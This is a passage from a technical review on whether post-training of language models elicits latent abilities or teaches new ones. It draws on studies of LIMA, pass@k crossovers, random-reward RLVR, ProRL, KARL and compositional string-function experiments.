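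The same experiment casts doubt on how LIMA measured success. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems using LIMA's own instructions for judges. It chose the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's answer 0.24% of the time. Because the judge favors style, a preference test can make post-training look almost entirely like a matter of style.

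All of this was supervised fine-tuning. Steady gains in accuracy don't prove that it taught the model to reason, because the model may already have had the skill and needed many examples to use it consistently. The team makes a stronger case that fine-tuning can teach by using facts about events after March 2023. Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended then, so the base model can't have learned those facts before fine-tuning.

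Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate shallow changes from deeper ones. They froze all of a Llama 2 base model except its output layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score for every possible next token. They then trained an adjustment to that layer to imitate Llama 2 Chat. This could change which words the model chose, but not how it processed the text before that layer.

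This was enough to remove unsafe and toxic answers on the team's tests, as full post-training had. On average, it recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one problem, a customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The base model added the wrong numbers. With the new output layer, it set out the right steps but gave the total as $894, while the chat model correctly gave $694. Setting out the steps was a change of style that made the correct answer easier to reach, but adding the numbers correctly seems to have required something more.

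### Elicitation without "superficial"

Lambert agrees that post-training elicits abilities from the base model but rejects the word "superficial". In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car that keeps the same chassis and engine all season but improves greatly through changes to aerodynamics and other systems. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of its pretraining unchanged.

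He thinks LIMA shows that a few examples can change a model substantially, but that its conclusion about how much later training can achieve is wrong. Base models can learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises their scores on hard tests. He attributes the gain to behaviour already latent in pretraining. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics prompts achieved more than supervised fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million examples.

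This last comparison concerns RLVR, where the number of prompts understates the amount of training because the model can try each problem many times. Lambert's later view that elicitation probably holds only for lighter recipes partly allows for this.

### How long a program the model needs

The dispute over LIMA was partly about words, since the hypothesis doesn't define "capabilities" or say how small a "small" set of examples is. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of program length:

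- C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ on task T.
- C(T, δ | model) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the model's parameters.
- The difference between them is the information the model contains about doing the task at that level.

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks require a long program when starting from nothing, but only a short one when starting from a pretrained model. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from nothing would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. With a pretrained model, it may need only a few instructions or examples.

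Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. These contained a prompt, a compressed set of fine-tuning examples, or a small set of extra parameters. Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 90 words of plain text. No base model tested scored above 29.6% without such a program. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo's score to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved it further.

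This partly reconciles LIMA with the power law, because a little information can produce most of the improvement, while the last few points take far more. The amount needed also varies greatly between models. Bringing the pretrained version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, to its best GSM8K score took about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per parameter.

Post-training greatly reduced the number of kilobytes needed to reach a high score. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, while for the post-trained version anything beyond 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. But post-training also raised the best score the team could reach with SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is harder to explain by easier access to existing abilities alone. Both models' post-training included the GSM8K training problems, so neither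 result separates a general improvement in reasoning from the effect of training on those problems.

The restatement also answers the objection from Chen and colleagues. Changing only the output layer gave neither the shortest programs nor the best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to call a change deep just because it affects earlier layers, since such a change can take very little information to specify.

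The number of trained parameters can also be small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training a few dozen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 would be about one in 800,000. Because the gap is measured against full fine-tuning, the result doesn't cover abilities that full fine-tuning also failed to produce.

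### How little information a reward carries

Reinforcement learning can use a lot of computation and still give the model very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues this for tasks with checkable answers in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

In pretraining, each token of text gives the model at most about 16 bits of information, and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or a millionth of a bit per token for tasks that take a million tokens. The reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, it carries about 0.08 bits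 on average.

Ord uses these figures to predict that reinforcement learning will produce deep but narrow abilities, without the unplanned breadth that came from pretraining. He cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that rewards for partial success could carry more information, and that a bit about success at a task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment.

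A low rate of information may not be an obstacle if the base model already has the ability. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching does to reach comparable performance. This is one possible explanation for why RLVR works so well despite Ord's figures, though the paper isn't a reply to him.

RLHF differs from Ord's case because its answers are usually shorter and its reward is a graded score. The human labels still contain little information, but this does not limit what the policy can learn, because the reward model's scores also depend on what it learned in pretraining. Training against a strong reward model could in principle teach a weaker policy distinctions that no annotator labelled.

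### Small changes with large effects

How much a change matters depends on where it falls, but the argument from economy assumes that a small change can't add much. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. On competition mathematics, the next-token probabilities barely differed from the base model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other.

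The team then generated answers with one model but took a few of the tokens from the other. Inserting a small share of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gains from training, while a similarly small number of the base model's tokens lowered the RLVR model's accuracy to the base model's level. The whole improvement therefore depended on a few tokens, most of which were already among the base model's plausible candidates. This fits elicitation, but the base model may still have been very unlikely to produce all the right tokens in one long answer.

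A short program can also be hard to find. If a model writes a certain proof once in a billion attempts, about 30 bits are enough to specify that proof, but finding it by sampling would take about a billion attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of each finished program but not the data and computation they used to find it.

Program length also doesn't measure how much a program works out while it runs. A fairly short program containing the rules of Go and a procedure for learning from self-play can take a network from random moves to superhuman play, an ability the network plainly didn't have at the start. Each game reveals only who won, so the results of a million games carry at most 125 kilobytes. Under the program-length definition, Go would not count as a complex task, because a short program can solve it without a pretrained model. The same could be true of some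 mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how long a program would have to be without the model.

The best support for the argument comes from controlled experiments that vary a model's prior knowledge of a task. *Bits That Count* reports that this knowledge caused rapid learning from little information. So when a model learns a task from a handful of labelled examples, it probably had much of the necessary knowledge already. That inference is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model can make millions of attempts and build on its own successes. Counting examples or bits also doesn't measure how often the base model would have succeeded without the training.

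## What base models can do when sampled many times

To test directly whether training taught a model to solve a problem, researchers let the base model attempt it many times. They have done this mostly for mathematics and programming, so nearly all the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF.

### Pass@k

The standard measure is pass@k (the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts), averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for that problem is

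pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct and k is 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ would give 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the longer formula is right on average, which makes it an unbiased estimator.

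Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 1% of the time. After training, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but its pass@1000 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
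| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The base model's success rate matches the trained model's at about 69 attempts and exceeds it after that. The trained model is far better for a user who asks once, but it can no longer solve half of the problems.

Developers also use pass@k to evaluate base models, because a single attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, notes that base models often make formatting errors and that their results vary a lot between samples.

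### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they started from base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that rewarded only correct answers to school and competition problems. For programming and images, the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so those comparisons show what RLVR added to earlier post-training.

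The team sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test after tens or hundreds of attempts. Programming and image tests showed the same pattern. At 128 attempts on the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points. Two trained models with especially strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind with more attempts.

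The trained models solved few problems that their starting models couldn't. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On one stretch of a programming test, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the starting model also solved 19 of them.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on:

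| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at 256 attempts are much smaller than the gains at one, and they depend on the algorithm. These runs used GRPO, but when the team compared six algorithms, three left pass@256 on the new problems slightly above the base model's. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 rose modestly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, as RLVR raised OLMo-2-1B's score on school mathematics from 58.0% to 61.3%. So the evidence that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that ordinary RLVR does little to widen it.

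Some crossings may also come from how researchers run the test. Base models tend to write longer and less disciplined answers, so a tight length limit cuts off more of them. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that this can create a crossing or hide one. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, so the problem is less serious for short solutions.

The test can detect an expansion when there is one. In distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning, a model trains to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and it clearly beat the base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained reasoning that the smaller model had not produced itself, whereas in RLVR a model learns only from its own attempts.

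RLHF has no equivalent count of problems solved. The RLVR results make elicitation more plausible for RLHF, since RLVR often runs for longer and with a weaker KL penalty, but they don't measure elicitation in RLHF.

### Patterns from the pretraining data

Researchers usually don't know what was in a base model's pretraining data, so they can't trace where a trained model's behaviour came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included three sets of solved mathematics problems in recognisable formats, two with solutions written as code and one with solutions in ordinary language.

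The team then ran RLVR on school mathematics problems. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model had switched to writing nearly everything in one of the three formats. Accuracy rose most sharply during this switch. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

Training usually converged on the format in which the base model's answers were most accurate, even when another format was more common. In one case, 62% of the base model's answers were in one code format and 28% in the other, and training still converged on the second. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, training converged on that format even though its answers were less accurate, and the final model was worse. The larger models mostly converged on ordinary language.

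Choosing a format doesn't explain all of the improvement. A model pretrained on a single format also improved, partly by following that format's conventions more consistently, and training on school problems improved results on harder tests. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats and held pass@64 steady with little loss of accuracy. But Yue and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model had a much lower pass@128 with a small penalty than with none, so the penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety.

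### Better answers without training

If RLVR mainly makes a base model's likely answers more likely, sampling from the base model differently should have some of the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from base models as though they had raised each complete answer's probability to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

Squaring the probabilities of complete answers differs from the usual low-temperature setting, which favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose an answer can start with step A, which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, or with step B, which leads to three with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. Squaring the probabilities of the first step gives A 0.16 and B 0.6² =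 0.36, so the sampler usually chooses B, even though each answer that starts with B is less likely than the one that starts with A.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates. It writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and uses the base model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It repeats this ten times per block. No program checks any answer along the way. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

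| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The low-temperature setting alone recovered two-thirds of RLVR's gain in mathematics, and the new method recovered 87%. The new method's pass@k also kept rising with more attempts, while the RLVR model's levelled off. The new method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so RLVR takes less compute overall for a model that will answer many questions.

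The paper's largest advantage over RLVR was 59.8 points in programming, with a small Microsoft model called Phi-3.5-mini. That result needs more caution, because RLVR had lowered the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Phi-3.5-mini was also not a base model, since it had already learned to follow instructions. The Qwen results are better evidence that the base models contained most of what RLVR brought out.

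### Random rewards

Training may improve a model's accuracy even when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Even rewards that tended to favour wrong answers could improve some models.

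Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Math's gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards don't favour any particular behaviour, so clipping tilts the updates towards what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code without running it, and training with uninformative rewards increased the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from these rewards, apparently because they had no equally useful behaviour to amplify.

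Another explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems had appeared in the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this explains the Qwen results. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

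*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third account, which emphasises the strength of the starting model. According to the review, the evidence is that the clipping effect is too small to guide training and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the question remains open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests the starting model's role more cleanly. The researchers trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, saved at different stages before post-training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more on average, but its results also varied more.

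A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement must have come largely from earlier training. This supports elicitation, but on a contaminated test the training may be eliciting memorised answers rather than an ability to reason. The results also don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary, since the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

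### Twenty-nine problems, and the format of the answer

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) tested 29 school mathematics problems that RLVR had apparently taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve. The model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, but the "before" test was a single attempt in which it always chose the most probable token. When the team sampled the base model repeatedly, it solved 60% of the problems within 4 attempts, 91% within 16, and all 29 within 64.

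A single sampled attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were never far beyond the base model's ability. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have an ability even when its first answer is wrong, but it doesn't cover problems the base model almost never solves.

Much of the effect of short training was on the format of the answer. Du and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and graded its answers in two ways. The strict grade, like the reward, required the answer to appear inside a set marker, while the lenient grade accepted it anywhere. Training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

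The team then identified the internal features that training had strengthened, which mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and answer markers. Adding these features to the untrained model's activations raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%, about the same as training did. Features that arithmetic itself depended on were harder to transfer, and strengthening them in the untrained model recovered only 6 points of a roughly 34-point gain.

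Worked examples in the prompt had similarly mixed results. They raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from RLVR, which brought it to 76.0% without examples. On harder competition problems, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR, which brought it to 61.4%.

A change in answer format can also look like a broader improvement in ability. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives the example of a base model that ended an answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RLVR model put the letter B in a box, and a scoring program that checked only for boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, mostly from SimpleRL-Zoo, the average gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics was 22.5 points with public scoring programs, but 4.0 points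 with a program that also read answers stated in the text. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain. It accounted for almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. The effect was also close to zero on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already boxed their answers.

Short training runs may make RLVR look more like elicitation than longer ones would. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model was getting more answers right as well as formatting them better. This is accuracy on one attempt, so it doesn't show whether the starting model could already solve the additional problems occasionally.

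In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, more training lowered pass@256. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes such declines to continued training on problems that the model already solves. It also found that some problems the base model could not solve at first became solvable even while the average fell. Whether much longer training on more varied tasks has the same effects is a separate question.

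### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the team first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution to 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a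 set of tests.

At least one example in the paper is less convincing than it looks. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the base model correctly answers 73. In its final attempt, it takes the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 to be 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and 468 to be 805 instead of 905. The method is right and the two errors cancel out, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

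Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A language model judged each solution's reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. The base model caught up when only final answers counted, as it had for Yue and colleagues. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the AIME 2025 result.

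RLVR's advantage did not appear on MATH-500 or AMC 2023, where the base model already found valid solutions within a few attempts, or on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. If it missed errors, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one, because the base model made more errors. The true gap is smaller if the judge rejected valid but untidy solutions. Assuming the gap is real, RLVR taught this model to solve some AIME problems, by the standard of 1,024 attempts with a plain prompt.

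*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting reliability as the share of problems a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. It proves that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares. At k = 256, the weights centre on a success rate of about 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly measures how many problems a model solves at least that often. In the example at the start of this section, the base model scores higher at 256 attempts, but the trained model solves half of the problems at least half the time, and the base model solves none that reliably.

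### The value of turning one success in 256 into one in one

Even if RLVR adds no new solutions, making a rare one common can be very useful. A user who can't check answers can't pick out one correct answer from 255 wrong ones. A programmer with good tests could find it, but would need about 256 attempts on average.

Yue and colleagues used the base model's pass@256 as a rough ceiling on what RLVR could make reliable. On new competition problems, the models trained with each algorithm they compared scored more than 40 percentage points below that ceiling on a single attempt. By this measure, RLVR had not yet achieved most of the possible gain from elicitation.

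Reliability matters even more for open-ended requests, because no program can pick out the best of 256 letters of condolence, and a reward model may select one that it scores too highly.

The gain is larger still in tasks with several steps. If a model gets each of three independent steps right once in 256 attempts, it completes all three about once in 17 million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all three 73% of the time. Training can therefore bring a whole task within the model's practical reach by making each step reliable, even if it taught the model none of the steps.

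## When reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Base models match their trained versions mainly on mathematics and programming problems, which resemble much of their pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that this resemblance is why reinforcement learning seems to add so little there, since there is little need for training to build a skill that the model already has. A better test of whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills uses problems that the starting model almost never solves.

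Researchers have run several such tests since 2025, nearly all of them with RLVR. Supporters of elicitation can reply that the starting model would have found the solutions with more attempts, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many attempts it was given.

### Long training on varied puzzles

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known claim that RLVR can teach a model new abilities. A team at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for far longer than usual. On some puzzles, the starting model never found a correct answer, even with the most attempts the team tested, while the trained model reached a pass rate of 100%. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model on reasoning written by R1, so it was not a base model.

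The training described in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The team kept a small KL penalty but several times replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the policy can move much further from where it started. In the exact solution for a fixed reward, each round multiplies the probabilities by the same reward-based factors, so ten rounds with a penalty of β end at the same policy as one round with β/10.

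Average first-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Partly correct puzzle answers also received partial credit, so the policy could learn from them before it produced a fully correct one.

Wu and colleagues then gave the starting model far more attempts, up to 16,384 per puzzle. On a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points in a network need different colours, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

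The elicitation reply is right about those tasks, but it doesn't fit three others: colouring graphs with 20 vertices, transforming rows of digits, and a planning task called boxnet. On these, the starting model found more solutions as its attempts increased, but the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts shown.

Some of the original gap came from answer format. The starting model often formatted its answers in ways the checking program rejected, such as wrapping a boxnet plan in extra markup, so some of its failures may have been correct answers. The ProRL model had been trained on the expected formats. When Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats, the ProRL model still led on the three tasks.

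Across 3,404 varied questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were mathematics problems. RLVR therefore seems to have taught this model something on a small set of tasks, but made it worse on others.

Mathematics has exceptions too. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that the base model Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points behind its RLVR-trained version on competition problems, with up to 128 attempts per problem. Many of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested caught up within 128 attempts, though some needed more.

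### Search agents

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, makes a similar claim for agents that search a collection of documents. Databricks started with GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that could already use tools. It graded answers against reference answers, so the training was closer to RLVR than to RLHF.

One version was trained on biomedical questions that call for a short report, with each report scored by how many expected facts it contained. After three rounds of training, a single report from the trained model scored as well on average as the best of eight from the starting model. The better of two reports from the trained model scored higher than the starting model's best of 16.

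Another version trained on questions about an entity that meets several conditions. Before training, the model failed some of these questions in all 16 attempts. After training, it solved 37.2% of those failed questions at least once in 16 attempts. The team calls this direct evidence of new capability, but luck could produce much the same figure. If the untrained model had a 3% chance of answering such a question correctly on each attempt, it would fail all 16 attempts 61% of the time, and another 16 attempts would include a success 39% of the time. The paper doesn't report a second set of attempts by the untrained model, which would have tested this.

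The report scores don't have that problem, but they cover only 16 attempts. In mathematics, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. An agent may take 200 steps to answer a question, though, so 16 attempts may be close to the most anyone would pay for. At roughly ten cents per attempt, a thousand attempts at one question would cost about $100.

A further experiment suggests that much of the gain came from better summarising, a skill the starting model had in a weaker form. When an agent's record of its search gets too long, the agent summarises it and carries on. With GLM 4.5 Air both searching and summarising, accuracy on the entity questions was 44%. Using the trained model only to summarise raised it to 54%, using it only to search raised it to 46%, and using it for both raised it to 57%.

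### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first

ProRL and KARL both started from models that had already been post-trained. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether that earlier post-training changes what RLVR does. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RLVR directly to the copies.

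Applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs on early copies of the model failed to improve. Pass@32 also rose substantially. Fine-tuning the model first on worked solutions to the same problems raised pass@32, but RLVR then lowered it slightly. The team concludes that the narrowing reported in earlier studies comes from fine-tuning first, not from reinforcement learning itself.

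However, from 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the models trained only with RLVR ended up with about the same pass@32 as those fine-tuned first. The order of training affected which stage produced the gain more than it affected what the final model could do.

Thirty-two attempts are also too few to rule out elicitation. Fine-tuning before RLVR can't explain every case of narrowing, because Yue and colleagues also found narrowing in RLVR models trained directly from base models. Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with RLVR on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same problems. At 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model matched or beat the base model on all six tests, while the RLVR model did worse than the base model on four. One possible reason is that the pretraining data for these Qwen models already included many worked solutions.

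The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence about what RLVR needs from pretraining. Direct RLVR worked less well on harder, competition-style problems. Pretraining on an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gains from RLVR much larger. A model four times the size, pretrained on the original data, started from a higher score but gained no more from RLVR.

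### Learning to combine two functions

Nobody can list every skill that a base model picked up from the web, so Yuan and colleagues invented some. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated characters that stand next to each other, and func_15 puts each character in «quotation marks». The order matters when they are combined:

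- func_15(func_16("aab")) gives «a»«b»
- func_16(func_15("aab")) gives «a»«a»«b»

In the second case, the quotation marks separate the two a's, so func_16 has nothing to remove.

The team first taught all 25 functions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on correct solutions. After that, the model saw only the functions' names. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding it only when the final string was correct. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

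Two controls separate the effect of the problems from the effect of the training method. One model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions only. The other trained on the same two-function problems, but by imitating correct solutions.

| Training after learning the functions | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
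| Imitation of correct two-function solutions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Only the model trained on combinations learned to combine functions reliably, and it could also solve longer chains than any it had practised. On three-function problems, the starting model and both controls mostly ignored the combination or misread its structure. The model trained on combinations never ignored it, and most of its errors came from getting a single function wrong.

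The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a player can write 3 × 7 + 5. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions, with no further Countdown training, raised this to 35%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

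The elicitation reply has some support, because the starting model could already combine functions occasionally and solved about 5% of the three-function problems. Without some such successes, the training would have had nothing to reward. But on five-function problems, the training counts as teaching when the models are compared at about a thousand attempts. The trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have been shrinking by then, as it did on problems with one or two functions.

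*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the result with a model whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. The model learned simple rules for rewriting symbols. RLVR then enabled it to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate correct solutions helped only at first.

### Conflicting results on combining skills

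Other experiments have had mixed results on whether models can combine skills they learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RLVR on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned single skills in simulating moving objects and then solved 60–70% of problems that combined them, up from almost none. It still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

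Training on combinations gives more consistent results. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. RLVR on two-part problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 73.7%, compared with 46.4% for RLVR on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

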